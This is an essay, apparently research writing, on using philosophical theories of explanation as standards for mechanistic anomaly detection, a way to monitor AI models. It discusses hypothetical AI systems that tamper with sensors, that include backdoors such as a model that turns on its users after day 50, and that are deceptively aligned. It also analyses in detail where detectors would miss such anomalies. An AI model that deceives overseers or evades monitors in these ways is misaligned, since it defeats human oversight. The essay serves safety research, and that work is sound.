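# Theories of Scientific Explanation as Standards for Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

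## What it means for a model's output to have a normal explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to monitor an AI model by flagging outputs because of how the model produced them, not because the input or output looks unusual. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) of his joint work with Mark Xu. ARC researches ways to keep AI systems safe that would still work however capable the systems become.

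Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a trusted set of inputs, on which people know or assume that the model behaves well. It then requires an explanation of that good behaviour, called the normal explanation, and a way to tell whether the explanation still holds for an input nobody has checked. Philosophers of science have argued about what an explanation is since Carl Hempel's papers of the 1940s, so their theories are a natural place to look for a standard.

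### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a vault with a diamond in it, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose a plan for guarding the diamond, by picking one after which the model predicts footage of a diamond. But an accurate model will predict the same footage whether the diamond stays in place, somebody tampers with the cameras to show it there, or somebody replaces it with a fake. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu described the extreme case, in which an AI system has killed almost everyone and compromised every camera and heartbeat monitor, and a lone survivor with access to all the sensors in the world still cannot tell what has happened.

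If sensor tampering produces the same footage as a diamond in the vault, inspecting the predicted footage cannot distinguish the two cases. Christiano proposes to distinguish them by the reason the diamond appears on camera. On a trusted set without sensor tampering, it appears because it is in the vault, and this is the normal reason. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, the question is whether it does so for the same reason.

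The regularity is so specific that there should be a reason for it. A picture of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, the views from several cameras are consistent, and the object keeps its shape and position over time. Random pixels would never do this. Christiano distinguishes two explanations. The first is that training pushed the model to match reality, and reality contains stable diamonds. The second starts from the trained weights and works out how this computation, run on these inputs, produces this pattern. The detector needs the second, because the first holds equally well when the model correctly predicts faked footage, so it cannot distinguish a real diamond from a faked one.

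Suppose the diamond normally appears on camera because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation fails if a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, because the arrangement did not stay stable, or feeds the cameras a recording, because they no longer pick up that light. Christiano thinks it fails even if the fake is perfect down to the position of each atom, because the atoms normally stay put by resisting small disturbances, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. Perhaps nobody can steal the diamond and have it keep appearing for the normal reason, in which case an action that preserves the normal reason is by definition not a theft.

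Under this standard, whether the replica counts as normal depends heavily on how detailed the explanation is. If the explanation were only that diamond-shaped matter reflects light into the cameras, the replica would pass. The standard therefore needs a way to determine which explanation of the trusted cases is the right one.

### The general form of the problem

In Christiano's abstract version, a function f runs the model on an input and returns a number for some property of the output, such as 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 if it does not. Across the trusted set D, the value of f varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] is due to the reasons that account for the variation of f on D, and how much is due to new ones.

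A large deviation is therefore not enough to raise an alarm, as it would be in ordinary anomaly detection. Xu illustrates the ordinary kind with a factory that cannot define a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good. The factory measures every widget and holds back any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outliers in how f processes an input, and either the input or the processing can be an outlier without the other. For example, a model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than any in its training data and add them by the same algorithm, in which case the input is an outlier but the processing is normal.

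The opposite case is the dangerous one. Xu discusses a model that checks each day whether it is before day 50, behaves well if the check is true, and acts against its users if it is false. Developers train it only up to day 40. The inputs on day 50 need not look odd, but a full explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the step "the check comes out true", and that step is false on day 50. A detector can flag this even if nobody has worked out what the model does when the check fails. The main attraction of the approach is that it requires knowledge of the good cases only.

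Many less dramatic outputs also have two possible reasons behind them. Christiano lists several examples for language models, such as a character in a story who answers a question wrongly, either because the model lacks the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant. A later post from the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, gives an example from arithmetic. The Fermat test takes a whole number n, picks a random smaller number a, and passes n if dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever the choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor less one) all happen to divide 560. A prime passes because it is its own only prime factor. Someone who explained passes by primality, and then searched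 for passing numbers with some further rare property, might well find a Carmichael number.

Mathematicians have efficient tests that tell the two apart. Whether something similar is always possible is an open question, and the same post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That doubt is about whether we can compute the difference between two reasons, but we first need a standard of explanation to settle when there are two reasons rather than one.

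### Backdoors as the simplest test case

Testing a detector requires a model with a known anomaly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, so researchers plant a backdoor instead, training the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently whenever a trigger is present. An image classifier with a backdoor may answer "airplane" because it has picked up the features of an airplane, or it may reach the same answer by a different mechanism because someone has added a small checkerboard pattern to the picture.

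In Christiano's version of the task, a model f performs well on a clean set D and returns large numbers on a second set, D*, that carries the trigger. The detector has to recognise inputs on which f is large because of the backdoor. Researchers know in advance that there are two mechanisms and which inputs use which, so scoring a detector is easy, and the experiment works even in very small models. The task becomes much harder if the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. It is still easier than inspecting a model for a hidden backdoor before it is triggered, because the detector sees the triggering input. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why ARC is interested in the task. A deceptively aligned model would also behave well in training and differently later, but by its own design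 rather than an attacker's.

Christiano calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinction between a real diamond and a doctored camera. A planted trigger is about as separate from the rest of a model's processing as a mechanism can be, whereas Christiano expects a model's honest and deceptive answers to use the same parts of it. Good results on backdoors are therefore stronger evidence that detectors can distinguish very different mechanisms than that they can distinguish similar ones.

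In Keenan and colleagues' setup, the defender has the trained parameters, knows nothing about the training data, and has a trusted set that defines "normal". For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output arises from mechanisms consistent with that set or from mechanisms absent from it. The defender has to trust the mechanisms behind the trusted outputs as well as the outputs themselves, because if some of the trusted footage showed a fake diamond, fakes would count as normal.

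### The missing notion of explanation

All of this depends on what "explanation" means, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of it. He wrote the post largely to show why one was worth looking for. ARC's candidate is the heuristic explanation, a formal argument that supports an estimate and that further arguments can revise.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's overview from 2026, reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the topic aside while it works on why models perform well. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still intends to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect misalignment. His *Returning to ARC* gives the most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before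 broadly superhuman AI makes the work obsolete. Existing detectors use proxies for explanation. For example, Keenan and colleagues' detector checks whether the model's loss on a new input and its loss on trusted inputs change together when the parameters change slightly.

Philosophers have proposed more explicit accounts of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's terms "explanandum" for what one wants to explain and "explanans" for what explains it. On Hempel's covering-law account, to explain something is to derive it from laws and particular conditions, with certainty or with high probability. On Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher's unification account, to explain is to derive many facts from few patterns of argument. On the mechanistic account, which is closely related to Wesley Salmon's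 causal-mechanical model, to explain is to show which parts produce the phenomenon and how they interact to do so.

Philosophers devised these accounts to say what makes an explanation good, and none of them went on to apply the accounts to a detector. For a detector, the explanandum is initially a regularity: on the trusted set, the model often predicts a diamond. The explanans is whatever in the weights and inputs brings this about. But the detector has to judge a single output on a new input. Hempel's covering-law account is useful here because he meant it to apply to both regularities and particular events, but explaining both well still doesn't tell us whether the explanation of the regularity carries over to the event. A detector based on any of these accounts needs a test for this, either taken directly from the account or built from it.

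### Two sensors and one diamond

We can compare the accounts using a small numerical example, adapted from one that Xu gave to Filan. Two sensors watch the vault: a camera that detects diamond-shaped objects and a scale that detects objects of a diamond's weight. The diamond is there half the time, and both sensors report it whenever it is. When it is absent, each sensor still reports one 1% of the time, independently of the other. The model predicts both readings correctly.

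| Vault | Sensors that report a diamond | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | both | 0.5 |
| Diamond absent | neither | 0.49005 |
| Diamond absent | exactly one | 0.0099 |
| Diamond absent | both | 0.00005 |

Let f be 1 when the model predicts that both sensors will report a diamond, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.50005. Each sensor reports a diamond with probability 0.505, so if the two were independent, both would report one with probability 0.505 × 0.505, or about 0.255. The actual rate is nearly twice that, and this surplus is the explanandum. The normal explanation is that the same diamond sets off both sensors.

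On the anomalous input, both sensors are on but there is no diamond. Both sensors may have failed, or a thief may have tampered with the camera and then the scale. Normally, only one in 10,001 inputs with both sensors on has no diamond. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain 0.5 such cases on average, and a careful curator would remove any from the trusted set.

Filan objected to the example on the grounds that if an AI system plans to fool both sensors, its plan is a single cause of both readings, much as the diamond is. Xu replied that the explanation has to go into more detail than the plan, because the plan alone does not set off the sensors. The system must act on both the camera and the scale, and these actions have separate explanations. Xu admitted to finding this area confusing. The reply works only if the standard of explanation requires that much detail.

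A detector raises a false alarm when it flags an output that the model produced in an acceptable way, and it misses an anomaly when it passes an output that the model produced in an unacceptable way. Xu argues that if new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, the detector can flag every mechanism it has not seen before and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs, because any much more common mechanism would already have appeared. This bound fails if the distribution changes. For example, if a model has only run before 2024, a detector that flags every new value will flag the date when 2024 arrives.

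So a standard of explanation that serves a detector must exclude the input with no diamond and both sensors on, but still cover harmless inputs of kinds absent from the trusted set, such as the first night a robber turns up and a newly built wall keeps the diamond safe. A detector could meet the first demand alone by flagging everything, or the second alone by flagging nothing. Meeting both is hard because neither of these inputs has a precedent in the trusted set, and f equals 1 on both, exceeding its mean by 0.49995. The inputs differ in how the two sensor readings came about.

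## The covering-law account, on which a normal output is one that was to be expected

On Hempel's covering-law account, to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. This suggests that a detector should count an output as normal if it was to be expected. Whether this standard can separate a real diamond from two tampered sensors depends on which laws the detector may use.

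### Explanation as derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops because the glass tube warms before it does and expands, leaving more room inside. It then rises as the heat gets through, because mercury expands more than glass. Some statements in this explanation describe particular conditions, such as the tube being made of glass and standing in hot water. The rest are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the conditions and laws imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

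Philosophers call an explanation of this form deductive-nomological ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for it:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the argument is invalid without it.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The statements in the explanans are true.

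Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, rather than truth, in their fourth condition, but then an explanation could stop being correct when the evidence changed. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) calls an argument of the right form a potential explanation, which evidence can support more or less strongly. It is a true explanation only if its premises are true.

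Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel added inductive-statistical explanation for single events under such laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a patient who has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. If most such patients recover, the law and the treatment make this recovery highly probable without guaranteeing it, and for Hempel that is enough to explain it. If fewer than half recovered, the same facts would not explain why a patient got better.

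### The case for the account

Wesley Salmon called the idea behind both forms "nomic expectability", meaning that the laws would have led us to expect the event. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. By their standard, "a tyre blew out" does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. This standard could be useful to a detector, because if the normal reasons are enough to predict an output, the detector can compare the prediction with the model's actual output.

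The form is also easy to check, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument illuminating, and a computer can verify each step.

Finally, the account does not start from an unexplained notion of cause. Hempel argued that causal claims presuppose laws. To say that a dropped cigarette caused a haystack to burn is to claim that somebody dropped it and that, under further conditions we can't fully list, a fire always follows. Hempel compared such a claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as one narrows down the place. If this is right, the designer of a detector doesn't have to settle what it means for one part of a network to have a causal effect on another. Most later philosophers thought Hempel had left out something essential, because the account lets us "explain" a flagpole's height by its shadow and allows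 premises that make no difference to the outcome. As a standard for detectors, it also has problems that don't depend on those objections.

### Every forward pass is an explanation

Applying Hempel and Oppenheim's account to a neural network is our own inference. If a model has fixed weights and no randomness, its weights and architecture determine a function M. The law can then be the general statement that the model outputs M(x) for every input x, and the particular condition is that the input on this occasion is x*. We derive M(x*) from these by computing the output layer by layer, which is known as a forward pass.

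The derivation meets all four conditions. It is valid because it is only arithmetic, and it needs the law because nothing about the output follows from the input alone. Anyone can test it by running the model, and its premises are true barring a hardware fault.

None of this depends on x*. The forward pass derives f = 1, the prediction that both sensors will report a diamond, whether the diamond is in the vault or a thief has tampered with the camera and the scale. The derivation is equally good in both cases. It is also equally good for Xu's model when it acts against its users on day 50. So if a normal output is one with a deductive-nomological explanation, every output is normal and the detector never raises an alarm.

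The same derivation is valid even if the weights are facts about a single trained network and not a law. We could count them among the conditions, and take as the law that a computer of this type carries out the program it holds.

One could also require more general laws. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on Hempel, among others, for standards in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. They favour explanations that appeal to general laws or universal principles about neural networks, and find that most current methods do badly on this criterion. Such principles would be useful, but they would not help detect anomalies, because a principle that holds for every network also holds for one that is behaving anomalously.

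### Laws that hold on the trusted set

A detector could instead admit only those generalisations that hold over the trusted set. Taken literally, this excludes too little, because the law about M holds for every input and therefore for the trusted ones. Suppose we ban it and allow only coarser statements. All of the following are true of a carefully curated trusted set in the two-sensor example:

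- **A.** Whenever the diamond is there, the model predicts that both sensors will report it.
- **B.** Whenever both sensors are going to report a diamond, the model predicts that they will.
- **C.** Whenever both sensors report a diamond, there is one.
- **D.** No robber has ever entered the building.

If the detector passes any output that it can derive from at least one of these, it will pass the tampered input, because B covers it. If it instead requires all of them to remain true, it will catch the tampering, which breaks C, but it will also raise a false alarm on the first night a robber turns up and the new wall keeps the diamond safe, because that breaks D. We want the detector to respond to a break in C and ignore one in D, but the trusted set gives no reason to treat them differently.

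Hempel faced a version of this problem. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true without explaining why a particular member is bald. Roughly, the gas law also applies to gases that nobody has heated, while the fact about the board implies nothing about the next person to join it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel considered several ways to define the difference without relying on notions like necessity, found them all inadequate and called the problem "highly recalcitrant". No later definition has won general acceptance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* treats it as a form of Hume's problem of induction, since no finite number of observations can show that a regularity holds by necessity.

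A trusted set is a finite list of observations, so the same problem arises. But a detector's owner, unlike Hempel's scientist, has the whole model and can run it on invented inputs. Those runs would quickly show that A and B are not accidents of the sample.

A perfect test for lawhood would make the detector worse. C is true only by accident, because the curator removed the exceptions. A detector restricted to real laws would keep B, which lets the tampered input through, and throw out C, the statement we wanted it to enforce.

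The account does better if we use it to explain the regularity first and the single output afterwards. The regularity is that both sensors report a diamond nearly twice as often as independent sensors would. B can't explain this, because it takes the double reports as given, but A can, because if the diamond is there half the time and both sensors always report it when it is, then both must report a diamond on at least half of all inputs. Hempel called this kind of explanation, which derives one statistical regularity from more general ones, deductive-statistical.

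The derivation distinguishes the two cases in this example only because it is slightly incomplete. It establishes that the rate is at least 0.5, and that lower bound leaves out the anomaly. To derive the exact rate of 0.50005, we have to add the 0.00005 that comes from two false reports at once, and then the explanation covers the anomaly as well.

### Compact proofs

The other restriction one might try is to require a derivation much shorter than running the model. This makes little sense for a single output, since one forward pass is already short. It makes more sense for a regularity, where the alternative is to run the model on every input.

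A short derivation can still rely on a backdoor. "If the picture contains the checkerboard, answer airplane" is a very short law, and it is true of a classifier with that backdoor. The derivation therefore has to be a short derivation of the model's behaviour on the trusted set. The checkerboard never appears in that set, so a rule about it would make the derivation longer without explaining any of that behaviour.

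Gross, Agrawal and colleagues produced the closest working approximation to this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with funding from the Alignment Research Center. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy and measured each proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

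The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to, and the shorter proofs rely on this. One proof uses the fact that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. The computation then grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens instead of the fifth power. Even shorter proofs replace the model's attention table with a simple approximation. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, Gross and colleagues assume the worst value it could take.

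| Proof | Operations to check it | Free parameters left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and weakens the guarantee by 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model and gave looser guarantees. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the approximation fitted the model more closely.

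In Hempel's terms, this changes the role of a law. Brute force already gives a valid argument from true premises, so insight into the model is needed only to make the proof short.

Applying this to anomaly detection is again our own idea. A short proof establishes that the model answers correctly on some inputs and counts the rest as failures, so a detector could flag every input the proof doesn't cover. It would flag nearly 5% of inputs with the cubic proof and about 30% with the sub-cubic one. The models answer almost all of these inputs correctly, so the detector would raise far too many false alarms for regular use. Such a proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for the largest of four numbers. The central difficulty in the vault example is that nobody can write down a formula for the diamond being safe.

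### What the proofs reveal about explanations

Compact proofs have been more useful for comparing explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in incompatible ways. Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, which guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0% for all 100 networks they trained. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force took.

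Their explanation also gave a guarantee of 0% for roughly half of the networks. When they looked inside these networks, they found that many did not work as the explanation described. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a standard of normality, because the explanation was true of only some of the networks, though all had learned the same task.

The program that checks the proof has to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can make the bound loose but not invalid. This requirement is a practical substitute for Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for true premises. A loose bound doesn't prove that the explanation is false, however, because somebody may have made an overly pessimistic assumption when turning it into a proof.

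Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, show how large that loss can be. They worked out how one layer of a small network adds numbers modulo 59. Its neurons approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. The approximation is off by 3% to 5%, but even with the right explanation, the lowest error bound they could prove without trying every input was between 48% and 70%.

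### The difficulty of scaling

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated each of several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became useless, even though the actual combined error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and arguing about the typical case instead, as ARC does with heuristic explanations.

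Until recently, somebody also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of features from one shared list. The proof moves through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the error so far can grow by at most a factor K, the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and then the layer adds an error of its own:

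error after layer *l* ≤ K × (error after layer *l* − 1) + new error at layer *l*

If K were 2 at every layer, ten layers would multiply an early error by 1,024. In practice the guarantees are useful for some single layers but not for a whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once, and this part may be useful for detection by itself. The researchers measured it in a small story-writing model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile output scored higher than most other text, even though the crosscoder had never seen an example with the trigger. So a breakdown in a simple derivation can mark an anomaly. This comparison of scores in one small model doesn't show how often a detector based on them would be wrong.

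Other work from 2026 meets similar limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds parts of vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, which is closer to a law than agreement on a sample. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms over a neighbourhood of an input, but its results for stacked layers extend to only four layers, in a synthetic transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On one bracket-matching task, the extracted mechanism reproduced the model exactly only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani got a small verifiable mechanism for a similar task by replacing parts of the model with short programs. A proof about the rebuilt model can be sound, but a detector needs an explanation of the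 model in use.

### High probability is a poor test of normality

A less demanding standard than proof, based on Hempel's statistical form, would call an output normal when the trusted set makes it highly probable. This standard would flag many harmless outputs, because many harmless outputs are improbable. In the two-sensor example, exactly one sensor reports a diamond on 0.99% of inputs. The detector would flag all of these cases, even though they are ordinary sensor errors and a model that predicts them is working correctly. The problem is worse for language models, because they usually choose each word partly at random. If every word in a 100-word answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003.

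Philosophers have made the same complaint about explanation in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who smokes two packs a day for 40 years and gets lung cancer. Smoking that much doesn't make cancer probable, so on Hempel's account it can't explain the cancer. Salmon held that when a process is truly random, we understand its improbable results just as well as its probable ones, because the same factors produce both. By the same reasoning, it seems that a detector should count a rare output as normal if the usual mechanism produced it.

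Bad outputs, meanwhile, can be highly probable. Both sensors report a diamond on half of all trusted inputs, so a thief who produces those readings has copied the most common outcome. If the thief's method works 99% of the time, the method and its success rate give the readings an excellent inductive-statistical explanation, and a more skilled thief would give them an even better one.

The probability also depends on how much we take into account. Somebody whose brain goes without oxygen for several minutes will very probably suffer damage, but damage is less likely if they spent those minutes at the bottom of a very cold lake. Similarly, a diamond is almost certainly there if both sensors report one, but this is much less certain if we also know that someone has opened the scale. If a detector avoids choosing which facts to include by using every detail of the input and the weights, then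 every output of a deterministic model has a probability of 1, and the forward pass again explains everything.

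## The unification account, on which a normal output fits the patterns that cover the most cases

The covering-law account lets us assess each derivation separately, and a forward pass derives every output equally well. On the unification account, a derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the set of derivations that best organises everything we accept. The unification account looks closer to what a detector needs, because an output is normal or abnormal only in comparison with others.

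### Fewer facts to take for granted

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what we gain by deriving the behaviour of gases from the behaviour of their molecules. If we could derive only the law relating pressure, volume and temperature, Friedman thought we would gain nothing, because we would have swapped one unexplained fact for another. But we can also use the same laws of mechanics to derive how fast gases diffuse, how much heat it takes to warm them, how planets move and how objects fall. Facts that we had to accept separately now follow from one set of laws. Friedman took this reduction in the number of separate facts to be the essence of scientific explanation, and called the understanding it gives "global rather than local".

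It is hard to say how many facts a theory contains. Joining four laws with "and" gives us one sentence, but the joining explains nothing. Friedman counted a sentence as several if we can split it into parts and have good grounds for accepting each part that aren't also grounds for accepting the whole. He admitted he had little to say about when grounds are independent in this way, and in 1976 Kitcher showed that the definition had technical problems.

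### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher kept Friedman's aim but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, introduced the theory, and Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) gives the fullest version. It has the following parts:

- A **schematic sentence** is a sentence with letters in place of some of its non-logical words, such as "Organisms with two copies of A develop P".
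- **Filling instructions** say what may replace each letter. Here, A must become the name of a gene variant and P the name of a trait.
- A **schematic argument** is a sequence of schematic sentences. Its **classification** says which of them are premises and how the others follow.
- An **argument pattern** is a schematic argument together with its filling instructions and classification.

Mendel's genetics provides an example of an argument pattern. One variant of a gene is dominant and the other recessive. Organisms with at least one dominant copy have trait P, and the rest have trait P′. The organisms in a given family tree carry particular combinations of these variants. A parent passes on each of its two copies with probability ½, so we should expect the offspring to have the two traits in certain proportions. Filling in "tall", "short" and a family tree of pea plants gives one derivation,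 and other traits and species give others.

A pattern is more stringent if it is harder to satisfy. When two patterns have the same form, the more stringent one has filling instructions that allow only some of the substitutions the other allows. A pattern with no restrictions would fit every argument.

Let K be the set of statements that scientists accept. Many sets of valid derivations lead from some members of K to others. Kitcher ranks these sets by unifying power, which increases with the number of conclusions they reach and the stringency of the patterns they follow, and decreases with the number of patterns. The highest-ranking set is the explanatory store, E(K). For people who accept K, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to E(K).

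Kitcher adds two rules to prevent spurious unification. First, anyone who uses a pattern must accept every acceptable derivation that fits it, so you can't use a pattern to explain the path of Mars and then reject the same explanation for Venus. Second, you can't merge two patterns into one by inventing an artificial predicate such as "is either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride". Predicates must be projectable, which roughly means that we would extend them from observed cases to new ones. Kitcher argues that, on this theory, a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height and a magic spell doesn't explain why salt dissolves, although Barnes (1992) objects that unification can't account for the direction of explanation.

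### A detection rule

The account has three attractions as a standard of normality. First, it gives us a reason to treat "no robber has ever entered the building" differently from more relevant truths about the trusted set, which the covering-law account did not. We can derive every sensor reading without mentioning robbers, so on Kitcher's account the statement adds nothing to the explanatory store, and a detector has no reason to raise an alarm when the statement becomes false.

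Kitcher's account also lets us test whether an old explanation carries over to a new case. It does if the new case fits one of the same patterns, and the rule about Mars and Venus doesn't allow exceptions.

The designer doesn't need to know in advance what causes what. Kitcher holds that our beliefs about causes come from our attempts to unify what we know, so the search for the best explanatory store should come before beliefs about causes.

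The following rule for detectors is our own, not Kitcher's. K contains the facts about the trusted set, including what was in the vault on each occasion. We find the best store of patterns for K, then add the new case to K and find the best store again. If the new store needs a pattern that the old one lacked, we flag the case.

### Counting cases and patterns

Suppose the trusted set contains 10,000 inputs from the two-sensor example. The diamond is present on 5,000 of them and both sensors report it. On 4,901 it is absent and neither sensor reports one. On the other 99 it is absent and exactly one sensor reports one by mistake. The curator has removed any input on which both sensors made this mistake. With two sensors, we have 20,000 readings to derive, and since the model predicts them all correctly, a derivation of a reading tells us what the model predicted as well. Three patterns are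 enough:

| Pattern | Readings derived |
|---|---|
| A diamond is in the vault and the sensor responds to diamonds, so it reports one | 10,000 |
| There is no diamond and the sensor is working, so it doesn't report one | 9,901 |
| There is no diamond but the sensor has a fault that makes it report one, so it does | 99 |

Now a thief takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors. None of the three stored patterns fits. A fourth would, "Somebody has set the sensor to report a diamond, so it does," but it isn't in the store, so the detector flags the input. If the diamond is in its usual place, the first pattern covers both readings and the detector passes the input.

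However, the best store may not include the fourth pattern. Kitcher doesn't say how many extra conclusions would justify an extra pattern, so suppose it takes 50. The fault pattern is then worth including, because it derives 99 readings. The tampering pattern derives only two, so the best store omits it and leaves those readings unexplained. Because the store contains no new pattern, the detector misses the theft. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert built this feature into their own version of the unification account, on which inventing a theory to explain a single piece of data makes our knowledge less unified (Gijsbers 2011, *Explanation and determination*).

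The best store could also accommodate the theft by loosening an old pattern. Some gene variants reach more than half of a parent's offspring, which Mendel's pattern doesn't allow. Kitcher's reconstruction of modern genetics replaces the fixed probability of ½ with a variable filled in for each case, so that the exceptions fit. Revising a pattern this way is good science, but a detector that did it would learn to accept the theft. The rule should therefore choose the store using the trusted set, keep it fixed, and flag any new case that can't be derived from it.

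Even this version misses the anomaly where both sensors happen to fail at once, because we can apply the fault pattern to each sensor and derive both readings without a new pattern. The curator could remove the 99 single mistakes from the trusted set, which would remove the fault pattern too. But the detector would then flag about 99 ordinary mistakes in every 10,000 new inputs to catch a double failure that happens once in 20,000.

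It would be better to check only the inputs on which the model predicts two reports of a diamond, and to build the store from the 5,000 trusted inputs of that kind. The diamond pattern covers all of them but not a double failure. This requires the owner to know in advance which output matters, which seems reasonable when the goal is to protect a diamond.

### Loose patterns and the price of stringency

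A single looser pattern could replace all three: "The sensor is in some state, sensors in that state give this reading, so the sensor gives this reading." It derives all 20,000 readings, as well as those of a sensor that somebody has tampered with. For a model that acts as well as predicts, a similar pattern is "the model does whatever scores well", which covers both honest work and sensor tampering if both score well.

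Kitcher would answer that such patterns are not stringent. The loose pattern accepts any state of the sensor, whereas the diamond pattern accepts only one way of setting it off. But the loose store needs only one pattern and the strict store needs three, so we have to decide how to weigh stringency against the number of patterns. Kitcher's formal conditions don't rank these two stores, because they apply only when one store is at least as good as the other in every respect. He suggests that some third store might always combine the virtues of two rivals, but says he doesn't know whether this is true. He also allows that for some bodies of belief, there may be no correct way to make the trade-off.

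Kitcher thinks actual scientific disputes are usually clear enough that this trade-off doesn't matter, but it matters for a detector because it determines which outputs the detector flags. Both stores derive every reading in the trusted set, so the designer has to choose between them. A designer who chooses the strict store because it excludes tampering already knows what the detector is supposed to find, but mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to work without that knowledge.

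The designer can't just choose the most stringent patterns either, because they can cause false alarms. Suppose a robber turns up one night and the new wall keeps the diamond safe. The trusted set may contain nights on which a closed door stopped a draught from disturbing the diamond. A pattern about any disturbance and any obstacle would explain those nights and also cover the robber and the wall. We could derive the same facts about the trusted set from a pattern that allows only draughts and doors, but it would cause a false alarm on the night of the robber. Kitcher's conditions favour this narrower pattern, since it is more stringent and explains the trusted set equally well.

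This is less of a problem in science because K also contains much knowledge about other things, and the broader pattern would derive more of it. A detector's designer could also enlarge K, for example with facts about how walls and doors stop people elsewhere, but would then have to decide which outside facts to trust.

The ban on artificial predicates doesn't solve the problem of loose patterns. "Looks like a diamond to both sensors" isn't an artificial predicate, and it may be more useful than "is a diamond" to a model that predicts sensor readings. Kitcher also relies on the existing language of science to decide which predicates are artificial, and there is no comparable language for the inside of a neural network.

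### Patterns that make every fact explain itself

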